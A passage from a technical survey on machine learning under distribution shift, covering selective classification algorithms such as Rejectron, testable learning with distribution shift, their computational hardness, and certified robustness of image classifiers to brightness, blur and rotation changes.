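with probability at least 1 − δ, for any P and Q and any correct classifier f in the class. The definition limits refusals on P because no learner can limit them on Q if the two distributions have nothing in common. It also measures errors as a share of all test inputs. If h refuses 90% of a batch and errs on 5% of it, half of its answers are wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

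1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h wherever the learner has not refused.

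The algorithm refuses more than a fraction ε of the batch in each round, so it runs for at most 1/ε rounds. h makes few errors on the remaining test inputs because f is itself a candidate for c. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of them, f would disagree with h on all of those errors, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

Refusals on P are rare because the learner never refuses a training example. At most 1/ε + 1 classifiers define the refused region, so its complexity is of order d/ε, where d is the VC dimension. A region of that complexity that contains none of n training examples very probably has a probability of at most order d/(εn) under P, apart from a logarithm. Setting ε near √(d/n) balances errors and refusals. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

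err(h, Q) ≤ 2ε\* and ref(h, P) ≤ ε\*, where ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals (d = 2) with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this limits errors to 11.3% and refusals to 5.7%. For d = 10 the limits are 25% and 12.6%, and from d = 160 upwards the limit on errors exceeds 100%.

Step 2 is an ordinary training problem in which each test input gets the opposite of h's label and each training example appears n + 1 times. How hard it is depends on the class. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster PQ learners for some classes and training distributions. It also gives TDS learners, which may reject the whole test set but tolerate a moderate shift.

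### The cost of an unknown shift

Ordinary learning without label noise has an error of order d/n, much smaller than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ learning cannot achieve the d/n rate in general. In one version of their construction, P is uniform over 160,000 numbers, Q is uniform over the first 400 of them, and exactly one of those 400 is positive. A learner with 20,000 training examples has seen only about 12% of the 400, usually not including the positive one. It can refuse the rest of the 400, which make up about 0.22% of P, or call them negative and err on 0.25% of Q. More test inputs would not help, even if they revealed Q exactly. If the test inputs came from P, the learner could call everything negative and err on one input in 160,000.

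Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the √(d/n) rate by changing what the learner has to minimise. They charge 1 for an error and a smaller fixed amount α for a refusal. Their learner chooses its refusals to minimise the highest total cost over all classifiers that fit the training data. The expected cost per test input is at most

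α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where TV is the total variation distance. With d = 10 and n = 60,000, the second term is only 0.6%. This does not contradict the lower bound, because in the example with 400 numbers the distance is 0.9975 and the first term covers the loss. If the test inputs have nothing in common with P, the bound is slightly above α, the cost of refusing everything.

### When no classifier is perfect

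These results assume that some classifier in the class is right on every input. A small departure from this assumption can lead to much more error or refusal. Suppose that ten inputs each make up 1% of P and one other input makes up the remaining 90%. All the training labels are negative, Q is uniform over the ten inputs, and one of the ten, chosen at random, is positive at test time. The class contains every classifier that is positive on exactly one input, so one of these classifiers errs on 1% of P and on none of Q, but the learner cannot tell which. If the learner refuses all ten inputs, it refuses 10% of P. If it calls them all negative, it errs on 10% of Q. If it refuses some and calls the rest negative, its refusal rate on P and error rate on Q still add up to 10% on average.

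If the best classifier may err on a share η of each distribution, no learner can guarantee error and refusal rates that sum to less than √(η/8). Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this bound if it is given η, but the factor is large. For η = 1%, the lower bound is 3.5%, while Rejectron guarantees at most 30% errors and 57% refusals, even with unlimited data.

Labels that flip at random are less of a problem, because the learner can first train on a larger sample and use the resulting model to correct the labels of the n examples. The proof needs on the order of dn² extra examples for this, which is 36 billion for d = 10 and n = 60,000.

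### An attacker who has seen the model

So far Q has been fixed before the learner draws its sample. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for a much stronger attacker. The learner trains h, and n test inputs are drawn from P. The attacker then looks at h, the training data, the test inputs and the learner's code, and replaces any number of the test inputs with anything it likes. The learner decides which inputs to refuse only after these replacements.

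With probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible altered batch at once, the learner errs on at most a share ε\* of the batch and its rule refuses at most a share ε\* of the natural test inputs, where ε\* is now √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n. For d = 10, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, both limits are 7.5%. The limit on errors holds with certainty, because the argument about f in step 2 applies to any batch.

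The order of moves is essential because, once the learner has fixed its refusals, an attacker who finds an input it still gets wrong can repeat that input in the next batch. The learner therefore has to run Rejectron again on every batch.

### Letters and practical obstacles

The experiments used URejectron, a variant that needs no labels because it looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs and disagree on the test inputs. In its simplest form, it trains one model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and abstains on any input that the model classifies as a test input. Goldwasser and colleagues applied it to the handwritten letters described earlier, with 56,000 training images and 48,000 test images. They used a random forest, which misclassified 3.6% of ordinary letters, and a small neural network, which misclassified 1.3%.

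SelectiveNet failed on the batch with near-copies of misread letters. URejectron's published curves show that, with a suitable cut-off, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it classified in that batch. Both methods did well on the batch with capitals, where SelectiveNet rejected 46% of the images, most of them capitals.

The attack was easy to spot because 24,000 of the test images were near-copies of eight originals. The model's error rate was 3.6%, so the attacker could have found about 860 different misread letters among the 24,000 reserved for testing. A batch built from those would look much more like ordinary handwriting.

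Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list three obstacles to using Rejectron. It handles only two labels, it has no protection against overfitting, and it copies the training examples so many times that each round needs on the order of n² of them, or 3.6 billion for n = 60,000. They replace the copies with weights so small that disagreeing with the model on the whole test batch counts for less than one training example. Their method compares how often classifiers can learn to disagree with the model on the test batch and on fresh inputs from P. A higher rate on the test batch is evidence of a harmful shift. The test outperformed existing ones, particularly with as few as ten test inputs, but it only flags harmful shift in a batch and does not bound the model's error.

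### What the attacker can still do

The limit applies to the average error over the batch. With the example's limit of 7.5%, a batch of 60,000 can contain 4,500 errors, so a spammer who sends fewer messages than that might get all of them through. The interval learner has the same weakness, because it answers "negative" for any gap with 31 or fewer test inputs.

An attacker who sends more can force refusals instead. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

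ref(h, Q) ≤ ref(h, P) + TV(P, Q).

If the attacker submits only inputs that P never produces, the distance is 1 and the learner may refuse the entire batch. If people review the refused inputs, they could have more work than they can handle. A cap on the attacker's share of traffic helps here too, because the distance is then at most that share.

The inequality can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a model learns which mushrooms are edible from 100 species, and the test photographs show nine of those species and one new one, all equally often. The total variation distance is 0.91, but if the model refuses no familiar species, it refuses at most 10% of the test photographs. More generally, the refused inputs that Q produces at most Λ times as often as P have total probability at most Λ · ref(h, P) under Q.

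In the example, the learner refuses at most 7.5% of natural inputs whatever the attacker does, so honest users whose inputs reach the model unaltered are fairly safe as a group. But the attacker may be able to choose which of them the learner refuses. If one dialect accounts for 5% of ordinary messages, the learner could refuse every message in that dialect without exceeding the limit. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven refusals can be harmful and that collecting more representative training data is sometimes the better remedy.

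The guarantee also requires that the correct label of each input stays the same. If the labels flip while the inputs still come from P, Rejectron refuses few inputs and gets nearly every answer wrong. The assumption is reasonable for a filter that detects illegal images, as long as the law doesn't change, because the law defines the category by the image alone.

Finally, the batch has to be large. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test inputs, which for d = 10 and ε = 1% is 100,000 of each, ignoring constants. A service that must answer at once can run the check at the end of the day and withdraw the answers it should not have given. This helps with images on a website, but it is too late for a program that has already run.

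### Guarantees for single inputs

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) does without the batch by again requiring no errors. Its learner guarantees an answer only if every classifier in the class that fits the training data gives the same one. If f is in the class, every guaranteed answer is correct, whatever Q is and however few inputs the attacker sends. No learner can guarantee more, because where two such classifiers disagree, either could be f.

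This works even for inputs far from the training data. A threshold learner trained on inputs between 0 and 1 can certify the label "positive" at 2, where P has no probability. How much of Q the learner covers depends on a disagreement coefficient Θ. For each r above some ε, consider the set of inputs on which the classifiers that differ from f with probability at most r under P do not all agree. Θ is the largest ratio of that set's probability under Q to r. With enough training data (of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε²), the learner covers at least 1 − Θε − δ of Q on average.

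For thresholds with the boundary at 0.5 and test inputs spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, Θ is 10. With 1,000 training examples, the learner abstains on about 1% of those inputs. If the class instead consists of intervals and every training label is negative, tiny intervals can lie anywhere, so Θ is 1/ε and the bound guarantees no coverage.

Rejectron refuses an input only if some classifier that fits the training data contradicts h there, so it answers every input that this learner would answer, and often many more. Any of these additional answers may be wrong. A malware scanner facing a few carefully chosen files would benefit more from the learner's stricter rule, provided that the rule allows enough answers to be useful.

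Balcan and colleagues also give each answer a radius, and guarantee that the answer is correct if an attacker has moved the input by no more than that distance. Ordinary robustness certificates guarantee only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier that always answers "negative" would satisfy them. For linear classifiers and bell-shaped data with unit variance in every direction, the guarantee still covers at least 90% of inputs, apart from sampling error, when an attacker moves them by at most 0.05. Computing the covered regions efficiently for neural networks is an open problem.

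### Learning when to stop

A robot or a game-playing program makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it sees next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to programs that learn by imitating an expert. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment. In the test environment, which may respond differently, it sees only the situations. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

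Running Rejectron separately at every step would make the required data grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron instead picks a small set of validators, which are other policies that fit all the demonstrations. The program follows its own policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. For policies without randomness, the stopping rate in training and the excess cost at test time (as a share of the highest possible cost) are both of order √(ln M/n), where M is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of demonstrations of each kind. These bounds do not depend on the length of an episode. When M and n are both a million and δ = 0.05, the stopping rate and the excess cost are each at most 14%.

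The experiments used only 30 labelled demonstrations and an approximate version of the algorithm, so the theorem does not cover them. When the program stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how far this closed the score gap between the plain imitator and the expert.

| Task | Change at test time | Training episodes stopped | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
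| Crazy Climber | harder mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | harder mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | harder mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| BipedalWalker | motors at 40% of torque | 1.6% | 51% |

The program could close the whole gap by handing over to an expert at the start of every test episode, so these figures depend on how often it stops at test time, which the method does not control. Goel, Pei and Wang acknowledge that a large shift can make it stop in nearly every episode. Carefully chosen validators clearly beat randomly chosen ones only on Pendulum. The method closed none of the gap when the walker received a single shove at the start, because the situations that followed resembled those in training.

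The hardest requirement for a defender to meet may be recordings of an expert in the test environment. These may not exist before deployment, and they become outdated if an attacker changes the environment afterwards.

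## How much computation do these guarantees cost?

The theorems about Rejectron cover the number of examples it needs but not its running time. Kalai and Kanade explain that Rejectron searches for classifiers that contradict the model on the test inputs, which requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on data that usually no classifier in the class fits perfectly. For halfspaces, or linear classifiers, which split the input space with a flat boundary, linear programming quickly finds a classifier with no errors if one exists. If none exists, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

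The discrepancy between P and Q also takes a lot of computation. Halfspaces can split 1,000 inputs with 20 features in nearly 10^42 ways, and the discrepancy is a maximum over pairs of such splits. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) points out that all known algorithms for computing it take exponential time, even for halfspaces. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that computing it is hard in general.

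### Rejecting the whole test set

Klivans and colleagues made the problem easier by letting the learner reject the entire test set. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier h that answers every input. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

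- **Soundness.** If the learner accepts, err(h, Q) is at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every test distribution Q, so the defender doesn't have to assume a limit on the shift. An error bound of ε does require the correct labels to match a single classifier in the class. Otherwise the bound becomes ε plus a multiple of the joint error λ, and no TDS learner can avoid the λ term.

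Completeness is a weak requirement because it allows the learner to reject whenever Q differs from P, even slightly. An attacker who only wants to shut down a service can exploit this.

### Matching averages

The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as x₁² or x₁x₂³. The learner rejects the test set if its moments differ noticeably from those of P.

Checking only a few moments does not guarantee a small error. In the threshold example, P is uniform between 0 and 1, so x, x² and x³ average 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Suppose the attacker puts two thirds of the test inputs just above 0.5, where the learned threshold is wrong, and splits the rest equally between 0 and 1. All three averages barely change, but the error is two thirds. If the learner checks the averages of all powers up to x⁹, the attacker can put at most about 28% of the inputs at such a point. Reducing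 that share to 1% takes about 300 averages.

For richer classes, the proof relies on sandwiching polynomials. The labels are +1 and −1, and f is the correct classifier. Suppose there are two polynomials of degree j, low and high, with low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ high(x) for every possible input x, and that the average of (high − low)² under P is at most ε. Without being given these polynomials, the learner fits a polynomial g of degree j to the training labels by least squares and predicts the sign of g. Since low was a candidate for g, the average of (f − g)² under P is at most ε, apart from sampling error.

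The sign of g is wrong only where (f − g)² is at least 1. Averaging over the test set therefore gives

error ≤ average of (f − g)² ≤ 2 · average of (high − low)² + 2 · average of (low − g)².

The unknown f no longer appears on the right-hand side, which contains only averages of polynomials of degree 2j. If the test set has the same moments as P up to that degree, these averages are the same as under P, where the two terms are at most 2ε and 8ε. The error on the test set is therefore at most about 10ε.

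The sandwich holds at every input, including those P never produces, and the argument depends on the test set only through its moments. It therefore also covers an attacker who picks the test set after seeing the training data and g, if the learner checks each new test set before answering. The learner also has to know the moments of P. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and 47 trillion up to degree 10.

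### Which classes have efficient algorithms

The table gives running times from Klivans and colleagues for inputs with k features. The exponents omit constants and smaller logarithmic factors. "Random bits" means that each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability.

| Class | Training inputs | Label errors allowed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian and similar | yes | polynomial in k and 1/ε |
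| All halfspaces | Gaussian | no | k^(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | yes | k^(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | random bits | yes | k^(log(s/ε)) |

With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, k^(log 1/ε) is about 40,000 and k^(1/ε²) is 10^200.

The faster methods for halfspaces use the training data to locate the boundary precisely, then check that few test inputs fall where the label is in doubt. For a threshold, this means counting the test inputs between the highest negative and the lowest positive training example, which takes far less computation than comparing 300 averages. The check fails if a halfspace is so lopsided that the training sample contains only one label, because the boundary could then be anywhere far from most of the data. In that case, the algorithm uses moments of degree about log(1/ε) to verify that few test inputs can lie beyond the boundary.

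Chandrasekaran and colleagues made the moment test depend on the trained classifier h by comparing Chow parameters, which are averages of h(x) times a product of features, as well as moments. The share of inputs on which h and f disagree is (1 − average of h·f)/2, and h·f is never less than h·high − (high − low). Matching averages therefore limit the disagreement if the gap high − low is small on average, even if the average of its square is not. This weaker condition makes the method much faster for some classes, such as logical circuits of fixed depth.

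Some classes that are feasible to learn without a distribution shift become much harder to learn with one. One example is monotone rules, where switching a feature on can never turn a positive answer negative. Klivans and colleagues prove that when the training inputs are random bits, TDS learning of monotone rules takes time exponential in k, while ordinary learning takes time exponential only in about √k.

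### From whole test sets to single inputs

A PQ learner, which can refuse individual inputs, is easy to turn into a TDS learner by running it and rejecting the whole test set if it refuses much more than a fraction ε of the inputs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that a TDS learner can also be turned into a PQ learner, with a polynomial increase in computation. Their method requires a TDS learner that works for every P.

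Suppose the TDS learner, A, uses m test inputs. If A accepts, the PQ learner can use A's classifier and refuse nothing. If A tends to reject, it accepts less often on m inputs from Q than on m inputs from P. Replacing the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time lowers the chance of acceptance by at least 0.003 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.003/m or more. Fixing the other m − 1 inputs at suitable values then turns A into a test of a single input that distinguishes P from Q slightly better than chance.

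The next step combines many such weak tests. Each input moves through a grid of checkpoints, where a weak test sends it left or right, so that training inputs drift one way and test inputs the other. The algorithm also runs A on the inputs that reach each checkpoint, and stops there if A accepts. This divides the input space into three kinds of region:

- **Accepted regions**, where A has accepted. The learner answers with A's classifier for that region, which errs on at most a share ε of the test inputs there.
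- **Test-heavy regions**, whose probability under P is at most ε times their probability under Q. The learner refuses everything in them. Together they contain at most a share ε of P, so ordinary inputs are rarely refused.
- **Training-heavy regions**, whose probability under Q is at most ε times their probability under P. Any answer will do, because they contain at most a share ε of Q.

The total error on Q is therefore at most about 2ε. The computation required is polynomial but enormous. The grid has on the order of m² ln(1/ε) levels, so with m = 10,000 and ε = 1% it would have about 460 million levels and 10^17 checkpoints, ignoring constants.

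The method runs A on pieces of P, and a piece of a Gaussian distribution is not Gaussian. The method therefore can't convert the fast learners in the table, which depend on the shape of P.

### Hardness when P can be anything

The equivalence matters mainly because hardness results for one model also apply to the other. Kalai and Kanade had shown that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, in which the learner must almost never make one type of error, such as a false alarm, even when labels are noisy. TDS learning for arbitrary P is therefore just as hard.

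Klivans and colleagues conclude that TDS learning of halfspaces to accuracy ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces. They describe learning an intersection of even two halfspaces as a long-standing open problem. Under cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of many halfspaces takes nearly exponential time.

Requiring all inputs to keep some distance from the boundary does not help. Rules like "positive if these features are all on" meet this requirement, yet learning them efficiently under an arbitrary shift would give a fast way to learn DNF formulas. A DNF formula is positive if at least one of several such rules applies, and learning these formulas efficiently from random examples is another open problem. The results don't prove that a fast algorithm is impossible, but finding one would solve problems that have been open for decades.

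The barrier disappears for halfspaces if the learner can query the correct label of any input before the test set arrives. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time PQ learner for this setting. It queries random Gaussian points, multiplies each by its label and averages the results. The average is a vector perpendicular to the boundary, so the learner can classify inputs that are clearly on one side. If too many training inputs lie close to the boundary, a change of coordinates moves a sizeable fraction of them away from it, and the learner repeats the procedure on the inputs it has not yet classified.

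With high probability, every answer this learner gives is correct, whatever Q is. An attacker who sees the finished model and repeatedly submits one input can cause refusals but no errors. However, the labels are hard to obtain. For 100 features, the constants in the proof require more than a billion queries in each round. The queries are also random points, and a random image is noise that nobody could label.

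### Iterative Chow filtering

If P is known and has a convenient shape, PQ learning can be efficient without queries. Goel and colleagues gave the first such algorithms in 2024. They also showed that a handful of extreme inputs can make a TDS learner that relies on moment matching reject everything. For example, if a feature has variance 1 under P, one test input in a million with the value 1,000 doubles the average square. Their algorithms remove such outliers before using the remaining inputs.

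Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues extended this approach in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) to classes for which only the gap high − low is small on average. Their filter cannot require the accepted test inputs to match P exactly. Suppose P is uniform between −1 and 1, Q is uniform between 0 and 1, and h is positive from 0 upwards. The shift is harmless, but h is positive on all of Q and only half of P. No filter can remove that difference without refusing many ordinary inputs.

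Instead, they require that, for some fixed R, no non-negative low-degree polynomial has an average on the accepted test inputs more than R times its average under P. They check this separately for the inputs that h classifies as positive and as negative. If a polynomial violates the condition on one side of h, the algorithm refuses all inputs on that side where the polynomial exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that the refused region contains far more of Q than of P. It then searches for another violation. When none is left, the error on the accepted test inputs is at most about R times the sum of λ and the training error.

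If the learner may refuse a share η of ordinary inputs, the theorem limits the error on Q to

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

Here λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the classifier that achieves λ, and opt is the lowest training error of any classifier in the class. If λ_train and opt are both 0.1% and η is 5%, the middle term is 4%, so even rare label errors loosen the bound considerably.

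For DNF formulas with s rules and random bits as training inputs, the exponent of k in the running time falls from about √s to about log² s. For a million rules, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 190, ignoring constants. This is a large theoretical improvement, but k^190 steps are still too many to run.

### Limits for Gaussian data

Lower bounds show that some problems remain hard even when the training inputs are assumed to be Gaussian. These bounds apply to statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, each with a small error. Gradient descent and moment matching both work this way.

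Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, proved that such algorithms need about k^(log 1/ε) time for TDS learning of a single halfspace, even without label errors, when ε is small enough relative to k. This matches the table. The hard case is again a training sample in which every example has the same label. An attacker can place some test inputs far out in one secret direction and arrange the others so that the low-degree moments still match. The learner has to rule this out for every direction before accepting.

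In November 2026, Stavropoulos proved a lower bound on running time of k^(c/ε), for some constant c, when labels may be wrong. It applies to a stricter form of TDS learning, in which an accepted classifier must have a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε. When Q equals P, a learner that meets this condition can be converted into an ordinary learner whose error is within about √ε of the best in the class. Ordinary learning to within a of the best takes time of order k^(c/a²), and setting a = √ε gives the lower bound. The best known algorithm takes about k^(1/ε²), which is far above that bound. The argument does not apply to the usual definition, because when Q = P that definition allows three times the best error, and fast algorithms for ordinary learning already achieve lower error than that.

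### Neural networks

All these classes are far simpler than deployed models. A halfspace is a single artificial neuron with a hard cut-off, whereas an image classifier or a language model has many layers and can have billions of weights.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS learners for neural networks. The networks predict numbers, and the guarantee limits their root-mean-square error. Listing all polynomial features would take too long, so the learner builds a shorter list from similarity scores among the training and test inputs. It then checks that no combination of these features has a much larger average square on the test set than under P.

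The training inputs must have bounded length, and the average square of a low-degree polynomial must not come mostly from a few rare inputs. Under these conditions, the running time for networks with one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the labels and 1/ε. The test labels must also be bounded, because a huge label on a rare input could make the error arbitrarily large without being detectable in the unlabelled data.

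The running time rises steeply for other networks. For a network of general Lipschitz units, with u units in the first hidden layer and t layers of weights, it contains a factor of about 2 to the power u^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε. For u = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, that exponent is 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The certificate that Weber and colleagues calculated for a large image classifier avoids this computation, but it requires a limit on how far Q can be from P.

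## Can changes that preserve an image's meaning be bounded?

The perturbation sets that earlier sections used for photographs allow only small changes to each pixel. An attacker can also rotate a photograph, blur it or change its lighting. Such semantic attacks may change an input greatly but keep the meaning that determines its correct label. (Text has the same problem, since a paraphrase can replace every word.) In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) found that changing the brightness by up to 40% of the pixel range cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%.

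Brightening an image by 40% changes every colour value by 102 steps out of 255, whereas the robust training experiments described earlier allowed 4 or 8. Shifts and rotations can change pixel values even more. For example, moving a picture of a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe turns black pixels white and white pixels black. The defender can't solve this by raising the limit on pixel changes, because a limit of 102 steps would also let the attacker turn almost any photograph into a nearly uniform grey.

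### Randomised smoothing

Semantic changes usually have few settings, such as one angle for a rotation or one number for brightness. Li and colleagues therefore apply randomised smoothing to these settings instead of the pixels. For example, the defender makes many copies of an image, changes the brightness of each by a random amount, runs the trained classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer.

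Suppose the random amounts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "cat" with probability p. Brightening by α and then by β is exactly the same as brightening by α + β, so an attacker who brightens the image by α only shifts the bell curve by α.

The defender knows that the amounts leading to "cat" have total probability p, but not which amounts they are. In the worst case they are all the amounts below some cut-off, because a shift to the right then moves the most probability away from "cat". Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The cut-off is σΦ⁻¹(p), and after the attack the probability of "cat" is still at least

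Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − α/σ).

This exceeds one half as long as α is below the certified radius, r = σΦ⁻¹(p). By symmetry, the same radius applies to darkening.

For example, suppose σ is 0.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the answer "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.897. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so r is about 0.51, and no brightness change of up to half the range can alter the answer. To certify changes of up to 0.4, p must be at least 0.84.

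The original version of randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, adds independent noise to every colour value. The formula is the same, but r is a Euclidean distance between images. With σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 copies in agreement, r is only 1.9, but brightening a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.4 moves it a distance of 155.

Blur needs a different kind of noise because an attacker can add blur but not remove it. For Gaussian blur, the squared widths of successive blurs add up. Li and colleagues draw the squared width from an exponential distribution with mean m. If the attacker adds α, no amount of blur becomes more than e^(α/m) times as likely as before. The probability of answers other than "cat" was at most 1 − p, so it is now at most e^(α/m)(1 − p). Keeping this below one half gives

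r = m ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

With m = 10, certifying a squared width of up to 36 requires p to be at least 98.6%.

### Rotation and interpolation

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30 degrees once, because the rotated pixels fall between grid points and the computer has to interpolate their colours. The argument about shifting the bell curve therefore fails for rotation. Brightness has a similar problem if the computer cuts off values above white, and the brightness certificates of Li and colleagues do not account for this clipping.

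For rotation, the defender uses pixel noise again and checks the image at a dense set of angles, calculating a certified pixel radius at each one. Let R be the smallest of these radii, and let M be the largest distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest checked image. If all the checked images get the same answer and M is less than R, every angle in the range gets that answer.

To bound M, the defender measures distances at many points between neighbouring angles, then uses a limit on how fast the distance can change to bound it between those points. In one setting for small images, Li and colleagues used 556 angles with 200 points between each neighbouring pair. Measuring distances takes little compute, whereas each of the 556 angles may require 10,000 runs of the classifier. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

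Other changes, such as zoom blur and pixelation, have no convenient formula. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to imitate such a change. This surrogate network encodes the image and the change's setting separately, then adds the two codes. The defender adds extra noise to that sum, which makes the changes compose exactly in a larger space. If both kinds of noise have the same standard deviation, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)/M\*, where M\* is at least 1 and grows with the part of the change that fails to compose. The certificate applies to the surrogate and carries over to the real change only if the surrogate's error is small enough. A test on sample images can estimate that error but cannot rule out a larger one at some other setting.

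### How many images get a certificate

The table shows results from Li and colleagues for 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate covering the whole range. The other columns give accuracy under attacks that search for the worst setting.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary classifier under attack |
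|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

When changes compose exactly, smoothing helps a great deal and the certificates are nearly tight. For rotation and scaling, certification reduces accuracy. The smoothed classifier for rotation correctly classified only 46.2% of unaltered photographs, and under scaling attacks the ordinary classifier outperformed the smoothed one.

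Each certificate also covers only a specified list of changes. Li and colleagues certified a combination of blur, shift, brightness and contrast for 32.8% of photographs, using smaller ranges for each change. None of these certificates covers an attacker who adds a shadow to one corner of an image.

### One image or a share of images

A certificate for a single image guarantees that the answer stays the same throughout the range, apart from a small chance (0.1% here) of misleading noise. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. The guarantee doesn't depend on where the image came from, so it also holds for an image that an attacker picked because it is unlike the training data.

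Certified accuracy on a test sample gives a lower bound on how often fresh images from P will be both certifiable and correctly classified. With 70.0% of 500 test photographs meeting both conditions, Hoeffding's inequality puts the share among fresh images at 64.5% or more, with 95% confidence. If U(x) consists of all brightness changes of up to 40%, the robust error is therefore at most 35.5% at the same confidence. Like other bounds on robust error, this one requires the original photographs to come from P.

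A further difficulty is that a deployed classifier sees only the altered image, not the original. This does not matter for brightness changes. If the certified radius around the received image is 0.51 and the attacker changed the brightness by at most 0.4, the original lies within the radius and would have got the same answer. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this reasoning fails for rotation, since rotating the received image back does not restore the original. Their strictest method calculates the range of values each pixel could have had in the original.

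They also offer a method that needs less computation. It adds noise to the angle and uses a limit on interpolation error estimated from training images. They certified that 91 of 100 handwritten digits, which an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees, get the same answer as their unseen originals. But the estimated limit holds only for about 99% of images from P, so these certificates for single images do depend on P. An attacker who can choose the originals could look for images in the remaining 1%.

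### Learning the set from examples

Many changes that people ignore, such as new lighting or graffiti on a road sign, are hard to describe with a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the perturbation set from pairs of images, an original and an altered version. They train a generator G that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The learned set is

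U(x) = all images G(z, x) where the length of z is at most ε.

The defender can then use adversarial training or randomised smoothing on z. Wong and Kolter trained a generator on twelve kinds of fog, blur and other damage to CIFAR-10 images. Against the worst image their attack found in the largest set they tested, adversarial training gave 55.6% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for training directly on the damaged images. Accuracy was 89.9% on three kinds of damage that were absent from training, but this damage was chosen at random, not by an attacker.

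They prove that a well-trained generator satisfies a "necessary subset" property, which means that U(x) contains an image close to the altered version in each pair. This leaves two gaps. The first is that the close image may still differ from the altered version by enough to change a classifier's output. On test pairs from CIFAR-10, the average error was 0.005. If this is a mean square over colour values between 0 and 1, the typical difference is about 18 steps out of 255, and 8 steps are often enough to fool a classifier.

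The second gap is that the pairs come from ordinary damage, not from an attacker. If the learned set captures all of 1,000 fresh pairs, then with 95% confidence it misses at most 0.3% of pairs from the same source. But an attacker has no reason to draw from that source and can search for changes the set misses, so no theorem about the collected pairs can show that the set contains the changes an attacker will use.

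### A model of human perception

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, try to cover every kind of change that people cannot see. Nobody can calculate human perception exactly, so they use a distance called LPIPS, which measures how much a neural network's internal activity differs between two images. U(x) contains all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of x.

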